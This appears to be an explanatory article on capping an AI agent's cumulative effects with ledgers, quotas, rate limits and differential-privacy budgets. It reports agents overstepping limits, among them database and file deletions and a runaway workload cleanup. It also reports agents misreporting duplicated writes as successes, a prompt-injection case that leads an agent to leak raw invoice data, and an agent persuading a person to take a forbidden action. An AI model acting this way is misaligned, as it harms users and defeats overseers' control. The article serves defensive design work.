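# Cumulative budgets for what an AI agent does, in units other than money

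## What it means to budget an agent's effects

An effect budget limits how much an AI agent may change in total over some period, whereas most existing controls limit what it may do in a single step. An agent is an AI system that acts on the world by calling tools such as email, databases or code execution. To call a tool, the model writes a structured request, such as a database query or a message to send. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next request. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, stressed that agents pursue complex goals with little direct supervision. Lotfi and Karim (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, point out that one agent may make thousands of tool calls while a human operator reviews only a handful of decisions.

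Checking each call separately doesn't limit the total effect of many calls. Lotfi and Karim illustrate this with an imagined agent that schedules traffic on a 5G mobile network, where part of the capacity forms a "slice" for public-safety users. The agent repeatedly lowers the priority of that slice by a small amount. Every reallocation passes the local check, and none breaks a rule by itself. Eventually the slice misses its required recovery time, even though nobody has attacked the system. In general, a limit of x on each step still permits a total of nx after n steps. A cap on the total priority that the agent may withdraw from the slice in an hour would have stopped it partway.

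### Charges, ledgers and one working day

An effect is a change that an action makes outside the agent, including what other people learn from the action. The unit is the measure used to count and cap effects, such as messages, bits or dollars of unrecoverable loss. The charge is the amount that one action adds to the running total, and the budget is the most that total may reach before the agent must stop or ask. The ledger is the record of charges. Software that the agent cannot alter must keep it, because a budget doesn't effectively limit an agent that can edit its own ledger. Most budgets renew after a set period, called the window, such as a day or a single session.

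*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) combines these parts into a design for companies that run many agents. It was prompted by the case of a fleet of purchasing agents that each obey their own limits but together overspend the company's. In the design, a layer beneath the agent keeps the ledger and determines how much of the budget each action uses, so the model never supplies those amounts itself.

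The units can be applied to an invented example. In one working day, a hotel chain's customer-service agent does the following.

| Action | Number | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up a guest record | 400 | The database is unchanged; personal data has entered the agent's working context |
| Answers a statistical question from an outside analyst | 30 | An outsider knows more about the guests |
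| Sends an email | 60 | Messages that nobody can recall |
| Edits a database row that has a backup | 120 | Changes that staff can reverse |
| Deletes a folder that has no backup | 1 | A loss that nobody can reverse |

That makes 611 actions, all of which the agent has permission to take. Whether the day's total was too much depends on the unit. If the unit is calls, the deletion is 1/611 of the total, but the owner of the folder would give it much more weight.

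### Money, tokens and running time

Agent software already caps totals, mostly of money, tokens (the fragments of text by which developers bill the use of a model) and running time. These caps are meant to stop agents from overrunning their budgets. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 such incidents and finds the problem across all major frameworks. Docker's agent software lets an operator cap all three quantities for a session, as described on its documentation page *Budget*. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers an enforced dollar limit per session.

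These caps do their own job well, but they are poor measures of effect because they can overstate or understate what an agent did. Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, a tutorial for Anthropic's limit, gave an agent 10 cents to write a market brief. The agent ran one script and ten web searches, spent 12 cents and stopped before it had started writing. Avilla then raised the cap, and the agent finished after scores of further searches and page fetches, having spent 1.83 dollars. The only result was one document in the agent's own workspace.

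By the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, an agent at PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car-rental firms, deleted the production database and its volume-level backups in April 2026 with a single request to the firm's cloud provider, causing a 30-hour outage. ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, added that the backups were in the same storage volume as the data and that the newest copy the founder could recover was three months old. No cap on money or time that leaves room for useful work would have prevented that nine-second call. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged deletion by the coding agent Claude Code that would also have finished well within the ten-minute limit in Docker's sample configuration.

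Every decision to call a tool uses some tokens, so a token cap roughly limits how long a runaway loop can continue. But the cap also penalizes caution, because an agent that reads the documentation and checks for a backup before deleting a folder uses more tokens than one that simply deletes it.

### Penalty, expected total and hard cap

An operator who has settled on a unit still has to decide what the total does. The loosest arrangement is a penalty. The agent maximises

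$$R - \lambda C,$$

where R is the reward for the task, C is the total charge and λ is a weight. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, proposes an objective of this shape for coding agents. It starts from the expected value of the work and subtracts weighted terms for money, expected loss from failures, and human attention, with each organisation choosing its own weights.

A weight of this kind sets how many points offset each unit of charge, but it doesn't limit the total charge. Suppose λ is 2. A run that earns 300 points at a charge of 100 scores 100, while a run that earns 60 points at a charge of 5 scores 50. The agent prefers the first run, even if the operator would accept a charge of at most 25. Raising λ to 3 reverses the preference, because the scores become 0 and 45, but a task that earns enough points would reverse it again.

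A constraint on the expected total states the limit outright. Its standard form is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent that at each time t sees a state s, chooses an action a and receives a reward r, after which the next state depends only on s and a. The constrained version adds a non-negative charge c for each step and a budget B. The task is to find a policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that solves

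$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le B.$$

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the most popular formulations in their field, which trains agents by reward under safety limits. One reason is that charges add up over time just as rewards do. A training algorithm can therefore turn the constraint back into a penalty and adjust its weight λ during training, raising λ while the average charge exceeds B.

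Because the constraint applies to the expectation 𝔼 of the total charge, a single run can still exceed the budget. Suppose the budget is 25 and a policy is equally likely to produce a quiet run with a total charge of 4 or a busy run with a total charge of 40. The expected total is 22, so the policy satisfies the constraint. But the busy run exceeds the budget by 15, and anyone it affects gets no benefit from the quiet run.

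Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how large this gap becomes. They trained five standard algorithms on simulated robot navigation tasks with a budget of 25 per run, and found that the average charge over the worst tenth of runs was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies exceeded the budget even on average. The one algorithm that met it had a mean charge of 19, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139. Simulated robots are very different from office agents, but the averaging works the same way for both. Averaging can also hide problems within a run, because low charges early on can offset high expected charges later, as *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) observes.

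A hard cap drops the expectation and requires every run to stay within the budget:

$$\Pr_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t) \le B\Big] = 1.$$

Training an agent towards this is difficult. Tetteh and Fleming tried four stricter kinds of constraint, including one that shows the agent its remaining balance and replaces its reward with a penalty once the balance falls below zero. On the navigation task with dense hazards, all four drove task performance towards zero, while the worst tenth of runs still averaged more than about 130. Some methods succeeded on simulated walking and running tasks, where safe runs that also earned a high reward were common, so success seems to depend a good deal on the environment.

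With a ledger, software enforces the budget instead of the agent. Before each action, the software adds the proposed charge to everything the agent has already used or reserved. If the sum exceeds B, the software blocks the action. In the two-run example, the busy run halts at 25 or just below, and the remaining work waits for a person or for the next window. Some of that delayed work may be urgent.

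Whether a limit is checked before or after an action matters more for effects than for money. Docker checks its limits between turns, and Anthropic checks between model requests, which is how Avilla's agent spent 12 cents against a cap of 10. Going two cents over does no harm, but if the action that exceeds the limit is a deletion, the harm is already done when the next check runs. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software layer on which agents run, therefore reserves the largest amount an operation could use before it starts, and settles the actual amount afterwards. The paper also acknowledges that if the accounting fails after an external effect, the effect cannot be undone.

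A strict cap on the total still lets one action use all of it. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by deriving a limit for each action from the remaining budget and time. An operator can combine a total cap with per-action limits, and probably should where actions vary widely in size.

### Five tests for a unit

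According to Mohammadi, a ledger only keeps the charges it records from exceeding the budget, and the real loss stays within bounds only if those charges are right. So whether a budget limits real loss depends mostly on the choice of unit. Mohammadi's account of how charges can be wrong suggests five tests.

1. *Someone can compute the charge before the action.* An upper bound will do if the exact figure is unknown. The default for unknown cases deserves attention: Docker's software adds nothing to the money total for a model whose price it lacks, while Mohammadi charges an unrecognised effect at the rate of the most expensive class that it might belong to.

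2. *Charges combine soundly.* The combined charge should never be smaller than the combined effect. Value at risk, a common measure in finance, fails here. At the 95% level it is the loss that an action will not exceed with 95% probability. Take two independent actions, each with a 4% chance of losing 1,000 dollars. Each has a value at risk of zero. The chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the pair has a value at risk of 1,000 dollars, and a ledger that adds the separate charges shows nothing.

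3. *Splitting an action does not lower its charge.* If only orders above some threshold attract a charge, an agent can replace one large order with several small ones. Counting calls invites the opposite trick. One message with 60 recipients costs a sixtieth of what 60 messages cost, and reaches the same people.

4. *The charge tracks harm.* A cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract are one action each. A cap loose enough for the drafts is reckless for the contracts, and a cap tight enough for the contracts brings the drafts to a halt.

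5. *A person can choose a sensible cap.* A hotel manager can probably name a number of emails per day that would be too many. Most units are less familiar than that, and Mohammadi grants that even a known business tolerance does not translate directly into a budget of charges. Some losses also resist a common scale. Leaked data and lost bookings may need separate budgets.

Money spent on the model does well on four of these. The software can bound it in advance from the maximum response length, the amounts add exactly, splitting a task saves little, and anyone who pays invoices can choose a limit. It fails only on harm. This partly explains why money caps spread so quickly, and why they would not have helped PocketOS.

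### Permitted steps that complete a forbidden workflow

A budget in any unit, even one that passes all five tests, can miss a breach that depends on how an action relates to earlier steps and to the user's instructions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user wants it to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor only the summary totals. A vendor's note contains planted instructions that lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but sending the file would breach the user's original restriction because its contents came from the raw invoice rows.

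In the scheduler case, the steps were all of one kind and the harm came from their total, so a cap in the right unit would have worked. The invoice case involves a read, a write and an email. Any budget large enough for a morning's work allows all three, and a tighter budget would block legitimate emails long before it blocked this one. A unit that measures disclosure would at least count raw rows more heavily than totals. But an amount of data that is harmless in one message may be exactly what the user prohibited in another, and measuring the amount does not distinguish the two messages.

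Detecting the invoice breach requires a record of where each file came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks each file's ancestry and compares a pending action with the user's stated restriction. They call its approval screen a "Cumulative Consent Ledger", though it keeps no running balance. The monitor flagged 69 of 80 test points at which the violation depended on earlier steps, but only 16 without its record of those steps. When the researchers let it block actions by an agent built on a small open model, unauthorised effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs, and completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. The attacks were scripted and the monitor had access to every event, so preventing violations would be harder in a real office.

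Ancestry also misses forbidden steps that an agent gets a person to take. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that is not allowed to take some action itself, so it emails someone other than its user and persuades them to take it. The ledger records this as one email, at the usual charge.

A budget therefore has to run alongside rules about which actions are allowed at all. *Agent libOS* is designed so that the budget limits how much otherwise admissible work may run, but having budget left never authorises an action.

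## Counting actions: quotas and rate limits

The simplest effect budget counts actions. Each action adds 1 to the total whatever it does, so the software can calculate the new total exactly before the action runs. A quota caps the total, for instance at 60 emails. A rate limit caps the total per unit of time, such as 10 emails an hour. The two overlap in practice, because most quotas renew. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), a draft standard for telling web clients how much of their allowance remains, defines a quota as capacity that a client may use within a time window. One of its examples pairs a "burst" policy of 100 requests a minute with a "daily" policy of 1,000 a day. The burst policy alone would allow 144,000 requests a day. The daily policy cuts that to 1,000, but a client could still use all of them within ten minutes.

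### The token bucket

A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket. (Its tokens are permits, not units of text.) The bucket starts with C tokens and gains r tokens a second, but never holds more than C. Each request removes one token, and a request that finds the bucket empty fails. If b tokens remain after one request and the next arrives Δt seconds later, the bucket then holds

$$\min(C,\ b + r\,\Delta t).$$

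AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* lists a bucket capacity of 100 tokens and a refill rate of 20 tokens a second for a call that reads information about host machines in Amazon's cloud. A client might use the bucket like this.

| Time | Tokens available | Requests sent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 100 | 100 | All succeed, 0 tokens left |
| 1 s | 20 | 30 | 20 succeed and 10 fail, 0 left |
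| 4 s | 60 | 10 | All succeed, 50 left |
| 14 s | 100 | 0 | 200 tokens arrived, but only 50 fitted |

A bucket that holds C tokens and refills at r tokens a second lets through at most C + rt requests in t seconds. With a capacity of 100 and a refill of 20 a second, that is 51,840,100 requests in a 30-day month (2,592,000 seconds). For most calls that create, change or delete something, AWS sets a capacity of 50 and a refill of 5 a second, which permits almost 13 million changes a month. The slowest refill on AWS's list, one token every ten seconds, permits about 259,200.

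Amazon sets these limits to keep its servers responsive and to share them fairly, and large monthly totals don't interfere with either goal. But they matter to an operator who uses the same mechanism to limit an agent's effects. Suppose the hotel chain gives its agent a bucket of 20 emails that refills at 10 an hour. The agent can then send 30 emails in the first hour, 260 in the first day and 7,220 in a month, though it needs only 60 a day, or 1,800 a month. The chain would do better to choose the monthly or daily total first and use the bucket only to smooth out bursts.

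### Pricing the 181 writes

Of the hotel agent's 611 actions, 181 are writes: 60 emails, 120 row edits and one folder deletion. A quota of 200 writes a day allows all of them. It counts deleting the folder the same as sending an email to confirm a late checkout, so the agent could delete a second folder, send one email fewer and still total 181 writes.

Separate counters for each class of action help with this. The hotel could allow 500 lookups, 80 emails, 150 edits and no deletions, so every deletion goes to a person. In the talk *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, Anthropic engineer Malhotra (2026) recommends limiting every kind of write, with a larger allowance for deleting the agent's own workloads than for changing areas it shares with others.

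It is hard to decide which actions belong in the same class. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, sort tools into four classes: pure (computes from its inputs alone), read, write (changes something that a later call can correct) and destructive (does something that cannot be undone). They classify sending an email as destructive because the recipients have read it. That is sensible, but it puts the 60 emails, and arguably the 30 answers to the analyst, in the same class as the deletion, so one email again counts as much as one lost folder.

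A counter for deletions alone separates them, but it still counts deleting an empty folder the same as deleting the only copy of the chain's signed contracts. The operator could count deletions with and without a backup separately, but then the backup check would provide most of the protection and the count would add little.

The software also needs a source for each tool's class. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's provider mark it as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat, but these marks are only advisory. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) surveyed them across 98,291 tools. According to Kovalenko and Redchych's summary of the result, providers use the marks widely, but the marks are too coarse to show what a call does.

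The number of actions an agent takes is a poor measure of the harm they do. A single request deleted PocketOS's database. The cloud provider, Railway, later recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware. Railway also changed its programming interface, which used to carry out such deletions immediately, so that customers can now undo them for 48 hours. The same request would still count as one action, even though it would do much less harm now.

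### Loops and floods

Limits on counts work much better when the harm comes from repetition. Malhotra describes an agent that was cleaning up computing workloads it believed nobody needed. One stage of its script evaluated to nothing, which removed the filter, so the script selected every workload. The agent deleted about 200 of them in 90 seconds, affecting the work of roughly 20 engineers. At that speed, it would have reached a cap of 30 deletions per hour in about 14 seconds. Malhotra estimates that a rate limit would have stopped it after a few tens of deletions.

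A neighbouring team has since capped deletions per hour for each kind of resource and each area of the system. People can bypass the cap in exceptional cases, but the bypass will not run inside an agent's session.

Such a cap limits how many actions an agent can take before people react. If somebody always notices trouble and steps in within two hours, a bucket of 30 deletions that refills at 30 an hour permits at most 90 deletions before then. The cap doesn't limit how much harm each deletion does. Some of the workloads in Malhotra's case were long training runs that may not have saved their progress, and any of those could have been among the first 30 deleted.

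AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends guarding against runaway loops with separate limits per reasoning cycle, per task and per day, and a cap on tool calls per session. The shorter limits catch a single loop, while the daily limit catches sustained high use. AWS suggests slowing down agents that are merely busy and stopping only runaway sessions.

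A count can also serve as an alarm. Malhotra's team tracked how many investigations into failed test jobs an agent opened each hour. One morning the number rose far above normal and the software paged an engineer. Each investigation looked reasonable by itself, but the agent had opened a separate one for each of dozens of failures caused by a single infrastructure fault.

### A quota on questions

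Counting works unusually well for questions to the user, because each takes some of a person's time and none takes vastly more than another. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) call a cap on these questions an interruption budget. They tested eight models, including GPT-6-Astra, Grok-4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B, on 382 customer-service tasks in retail, air travel, telecoms and online shopping. Another model played the customer, who started with a vague request and gave details only when asked. The cap was one, two or three questions, after which the software refused any more and the agent had to carry on without an answer. Without a cap, agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session.

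The cap didn't cover identity checks or confirmations that the company's rules required. The hotel would want the same exemption. Without it, an agent that had used up its questions couldn't ask before deleting a folder.

The researchers measured the burden on the user as an attention cost. Each question adds 1 unit, plus up to 1 more if it is hard to read and up to 1 if it wasn't worth asking. They compared each cap on questions with no cap, where agents earned 49.4 out of 100 points for their tasks.

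| Questions allowed | Fall in attention cost | Task points lost | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

Agents that asked no questions still earned much of the reward, so the last column is a fairer measure of the reward lost to a cap. A tight cap clearly reduces the reward, but questions after the third added only about half as much per unit of attention as the average question.

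By definition, this scheme weights no question more than three times as heavily as another, so a plain count can't be very far wrong. The researchers assumed this range, but human judgments give it some support. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with different numbers of questions, and in 90.8% of their answers they found the questions more burdensome in the conversation that had more of them. They found that conversation more tiring overall in only 62.5% of answers. The customers were simulated, so we don't know how real ones would react.

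The study also compared a cap with advice. Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on attention by only 16%. Malhotra found a written instruction more effective in a different setting, where one sentence in a guidance file worked about 80% of the time. Malhotra would still have software outside the agent enforce hard limits.

Capping the number of questions doesn't make an agent choose good ones. On the telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session without a cap and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When Zhang and colleagues had agents check each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers, the demand on the user's attention fell by a further 13% under the same caps, with little loss of reward.

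### Limiting the length of autonomous work

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes counting an agent's actions to prevent human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe. Existing rules often rely on the amount of computation used to train a model, which is a poor measure of an agent that does much of its reasoning after training. Many technical proposals instead measure the state of the world to judge whether an action would make it unsafe. Osogami objects that nobody can fully observe an open-ended environment or knows which of its features would warn of a catastrophe. Actions are easier to monitor, because developers decide which ones an agent can take and software can observe each one directly.

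Developers would first rule out any action that is dangerous by itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon. The remaining risk comes from combinations of actions. Once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk, the agent may take T actions in a row before it has to consult a human. Only actions with real outside effects need to count towards T, so private reasoning can be excluded. Osogami grants that length is not a direct proxy for risk, and argues only that the number of dangerous sequences grows as sequences get longer.

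In the hotel example, the obvious actions to count are the day's 181 writes. With a limit of 50, a person would review the work three times, which might well catch a misdirected batch of emails. But the count is the same for 181 edits as for 180 edits and a deletion. The deletion does the same damage whether it is the first action of the day or the last, so no limit above zero prevents it.

Osogami could reply that the developer should never have permitted such a deletion, but deleting a folder is harmless if a copy exists. The developer has to either ban every deletion or have the software check for a backup, and that check means observing the state of the world. In this case the relevant part of the state is small and easy to observe, so the objection to measuring states is much weaker.

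The evidence requirement is also hard to meet. With only three kinds of write, there are 3^180, or about 10^86, possible sequences of 180 writes, so even years of uneventful days would sample almost none of them. In practice, a regulator would have to assume that untested sequences resemble tested ones. A length limit therefore seems most useful as a backstop against harms that nobody knows how to measure. When a loss is easy to describe, such as a missing folder, it is better to measure it directly.

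### Many changes in one call

Any count depends on what the software treats as one action. *R³-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models reason under shared budgets, counts each command as one action, however many computing operations it contains. That rule may be fair for a reasoning test, but it would be a poor way to measure effects. The hotel agent could edit all 120 rows with one database statement and send the 60 emails as one mailing, which would reduce its count from 181 writes to three.

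An agent may batch actions without trying to evade a limit, since batching is ordinary good programming. Training can also encourage it, as when Kovalenko and Redchych train small models to finish tasks with fewer calls and turns.

The remedy is to count each thing that a call affects against the limit. AWS does this for starting and stopping servers, with a second bucket that counts the servers. The bucket for starting them holds 1,000 tokens, so one request for 1,000 servers empties it, as do four requests for 250 each. The hotel's software could likewise count recipients and rows, provided it checks how many rows a statement changes before making the change final.

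The choice of what to count matters a good deal when an agent acts on a large scale. A cap on deleted files would have cut short the 48,000-file deletion that TechRadar reported, but a cap on commands might not have, because one command can delete an entire directory tree.

Counting objects is more fine-grained than counting actions, but it still doesn't measure severity. If one database row holds the chain's cancellation policy, editing it changes the terms for every guest but uses only one row of the budget.

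### Writes repeated after an unclear result

When a call times out, an agent often cannot tell whether the call took effect. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on simulated services such as billing, email and software deployment, and checked the agents' actions against a record of what had happened. When only the reply was lost, the stronger models checked first and repeated the write in only 0.5% of episodes. When the original request was still on its way, the check found nothing, so the agent often sent another and both arrived, producing duplicates in 56% of episodes. When the network delivered one request twice, duplicates appeared in 74% of episodes, and the agent saw no error that might have prompted a check. Across the study, agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something.

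These cases affect a ledger that counts calls in different ways.

| What happens | Calls by the agent | Actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| The request gets lost and the agent sends it again | 2 | 1 |
| The request is late and the agent sends it again | 2 | 2 |
| The network delivers one request twice | 1 | 2 |

Overcharging in the first case wastes some of the budget. Undercharging in the last is worse, because the real total can then exceed the cap. Software between the agent and the service can also cause undercharging by resending requests without telling the agent. Polli and colleagues note that a proxy may do this and use up quota, and they let each service decide whether failed requests count. *Agent libOS* handles uncertainty cautiously. It cancels a charge only if the operation certainly never started, and it charges the maximum when the outcome is unclear and it has no better measurement.

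A more thorough fix is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent's software attaches to each intended write. The service carries out at most one request per label, so the ledger can charge once per label however often the software sends the request. When Li let every write accept such a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the second.

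But the service has to support keys, and the email service in Li's standard set-up, which was modelled on common industry practice, did not. A hotel using such a service should count every attempt to send an email as a separate email against the budget, and allow for the occasional message that is counted once but arrives twice.

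## Disclosure measured by differential privacy

The number of questions doesn't show how much the answers reveal. Suppose the outside analyst asks the hotel's agent how many of last night's guests needed an accessible room, then asks the same about every guest except the one in room 214. Each total is harmless alone, but the difference between them shows whether the guest in room 214 needed one. In their survey of privacy in agents, *Agents That Know Too Much*, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) call such combinations the classic reason for regulating aggregate statistics.

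Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a set of answers can reveal about any one record. Software adds random noise to each answer. Each answer uses part of a budget measured in ε (epsilon), and answers with less noise use more of it.

### Neighbouring datasets and noise

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in at most one entry. The hotel's guest table and a copy in which someone else's record replaces yours are neighbours. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

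$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

If ε is small, the output is almost equally likely under either dataset, so it reveals little about the record that differs. At ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is 1.105, so an analyst who starts out 50% confident about which of two values your record holds can be at most 52.5% confident after seeing the output. The second parameter, δ (delta), is roughly the probability that the privacy loss exceeds ε. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called "pure".

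Noise provides the guarantee as follows. Replacing one guest's record changes a count by at most 1. The software adds to the true count a random number z from the Laplace distribution, whose density is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,e^{-\varepsilon|z|}.$$

If the true count changes by 1, this curve shifts sideways by 1, and its height at any point changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires when δ = 0.

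The average size of the noise is 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the answer is typically off by about 10 guests, and by less than 30 about 95% of the time. That hardly matters to an analyst who wants to know how many of 4,200 guests ordered breakfast. But the analyst who subtracts two totals to learn about room 214 is looking for a difference of 1 between two numbers that are each off by about 10.

### Why the charges add

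The privacy loss of an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under D to its probability under D′. Under pure differential privacy, it lies between −ε and ε. The probability of a series of answers is the product of the probabilities of each answer given the earlier ones. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, so the total loss is the sum of the separate losses and can't exceed the sum of the separate ε values.

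This result is basic composition:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}}=\sum_i\varepsilon_i,\qquad \delta_{\text{total}}=\sum_i\delta_i.$$

The composition theorem holds even if the analyst chooses each question after reading the earlier answers. Few other units for measuring an agent's effects come with a comparable proof. Under the post-processing theorem, nothing the analyst later computes from the answers adds to the privacy loss. Splitting a question into two answers at 0.05 doesn't help the analyst either, because they use as much of the budget as one answer at 0.1 and their average is noisier.

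At 0.1 per answer, the hotel's 30 answers therefore cost 3.0. Basic composition assumes the worst case, in which every answer points the same way. In practice some answers make D look more likely and others make D′ look more likely, so the losses partly cancel. Advanced composition uses this. For k answers with the same ε and δ, and a small extra failure probability δ̂ (the slack), it gives

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}}=k\,\varepsilon\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\hat\delta)},\qquad \delta_{\text{total}}=k\delta+\hat\delta.$$

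For 30 answers at 0.1 and a slack of 0.00001, the first term is 0.316 and the second is 2.628, for a total of about 2.94. For 1,000 answers the terms are 10.52 and 15.17.

| Answers at ε = 0.1 | Basic total | Advanced total, slack 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.62 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 2.94 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.85 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 25.7 |

The advanced formula gives a lower total than simple addition only from the 29th answer, so it makes almost no difference on the hotel's example day. At 1,000 answers it cuts the total by three quarters, but the result, 25.7, is still far too high for meaningful protection. An operator who expects 1,000 questions would do better to limit the privacy loss to 0.01 per answer, which brings the advanced total down to about 1.6. The noise then averages 100 guests per answer.

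### Filters and odometers

Both formulas assume that the number of answers and the ε of each are fixed in advance. An agent exploring a database decides these as it goes. It might ask a rough question at ε = 0.05, notice something odd, ask a more precise one at 0.5, and stop once it has found what it wanted. The number of questions and the ε of each then depend on earlier answers, and therefore on the private data. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) introduced two tools for this case.

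A privacy filter enforces a preset budget. Before each answer, the software gives the filter all the charges so far and the proposed one, and the filter returns either "continue" or "halt". Except with a small preset probability, it halts before the loss exceeds the budget. A privacy odometer needs no preset budget and reports an upper bound on the loss so far after each answer. The bound holds except with a small probability, however the questions were chosen.

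With basic composition, a plain running sum works as both a filter and an odometer. *DDUO* (2021), which describes a tool for tracking ε while a program runs, observes that choosing the charges adaptively requires no addition to that sum. Advanced composition relies on losses cancelling over a fixed number of steps, but an analyst who may stop at any moment can wait until the answers happen to be unusually revealing and stop there. Rogers and colleagues prove that no odometer can match the advanced formula against such an analyst. Their own odometer is worse by a factor of at most √(log log n) for n records, and the gap disappears at the very small δ that most applications use.

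Filters lose only a constant factor. By the formula in the paper, a filter with a failure probability of 0.00001 needs a budget of about 28.7 to let through 1,000 answers at 0.1 each, compared with 25.7 when everything is fixed in advance. For 30 answers it needs about 4.25, which is worse than the plain sum of 3.0, so the hotel's ledger should use the plain sum.

### Budgets at the Census Bureau and Apple

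The mathematics doesn't determine how large the budget, ε, should be. The Census Bureau raised it repeatedly for the 2020 US census. The Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019) set ε at 6.0 for a trial release, and the trial data of April 2021 used 12.2. In June 2021 the Census Bureau (2021) settled on 19.61 for the data that states use to redraw electoral districts, with 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing. Data users had asked for more accuracy, particularly for tribal areas, small places, and race and ethnicity.

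*Census TopDown* (2022) explains that the Census Bureau divides this total, 19.61, among geographic levels and groups of queries until none is left, much like a fiscal budget. The total covered only one census product. The Bureau allocated further budget, again after feedback from users, for a later and more detailed release of over 7.5 billion statistics.

Taken literally, an epsilon of 19.61 allows the odds on a fact about one person to rise by a factor of about 330 million, enough to turn a one-in-a-million suspicion into a near certainty. The demographer Steven Ruggles told News Center Maine that "the inventors of differential privacy regard such a high epsilon as pointless". The Bureau replies in *New Papers, Code, and Findings for 2020 Census Data Products* that the budget represents a worst case. That is fair, and real attackers probably learn much less, but the budget then doesn't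 measure how much they learn.

The privacy budget does not cover some census figures. According to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022), the Bureau published the exact population of each state and the exact number of housing units and occupied group quarters (such as dormitories and prisons) in each block. Releasing an exact count has no finite ε, so the guarantee covers only what the noisy figures reveal beyond those exact counts.

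Apple's case shows that a ledger can control each item without limiting the total. In 2016 Apple began collecting data such as newly typed words and emoji from users who had opted in. Their devices added noise to the data before sending it. In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) reverse-engineered the software to find its settings.

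| Type of data | ε per item | Items allowed per day | Daily total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |

That makes 16 a day, but not every device had every feature, so the actual maximum was 6 on the Mac version studied and 14 on the iPhone version. The allowance renewed every day, unused amounts rolled over, and there was no lifetime cap. At 16 a day, the bound after one year is 5,840.

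Apple's software subtracted 1 from the balance for each item it sent, even for new words, where ε was 2, so the ledger counted items rather than privacy loss. Anyone with administrator rights on the computer could also edit the balance. The reports carried no user identifiers, which may make it harder to combine one person's reports from different days, but Tang and colleagues leave open how much that helps.

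### A separate ledger for each secret

An agent that remembers its user can disclose a secret without stating it. *DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a meal-planning app that asks a user's personal agent for advice. No answer mentions diabetes, but the diagnosis becomes easy to guess after many answers that all take account of blood sugar.

In their design, the model that writes the answers never sees the raw memories. Trusted software reads them and selects a "view" from a fixed public list. A view is an instruction about how to answer, such as to give advice suitable for someone watching their blood sugar, and one view on each list is generic. The software gives every view v a score u(v) between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the question and the memories. It then picks a view at random, with probability proportional to

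$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\,u(v)}{2\,\Delta u}\right),$$

where Δu is the most that a change in the protected memories can alter any score. This is the exponential mechanism, a standard way to choose an item, rather than report a number, with differential privacy.

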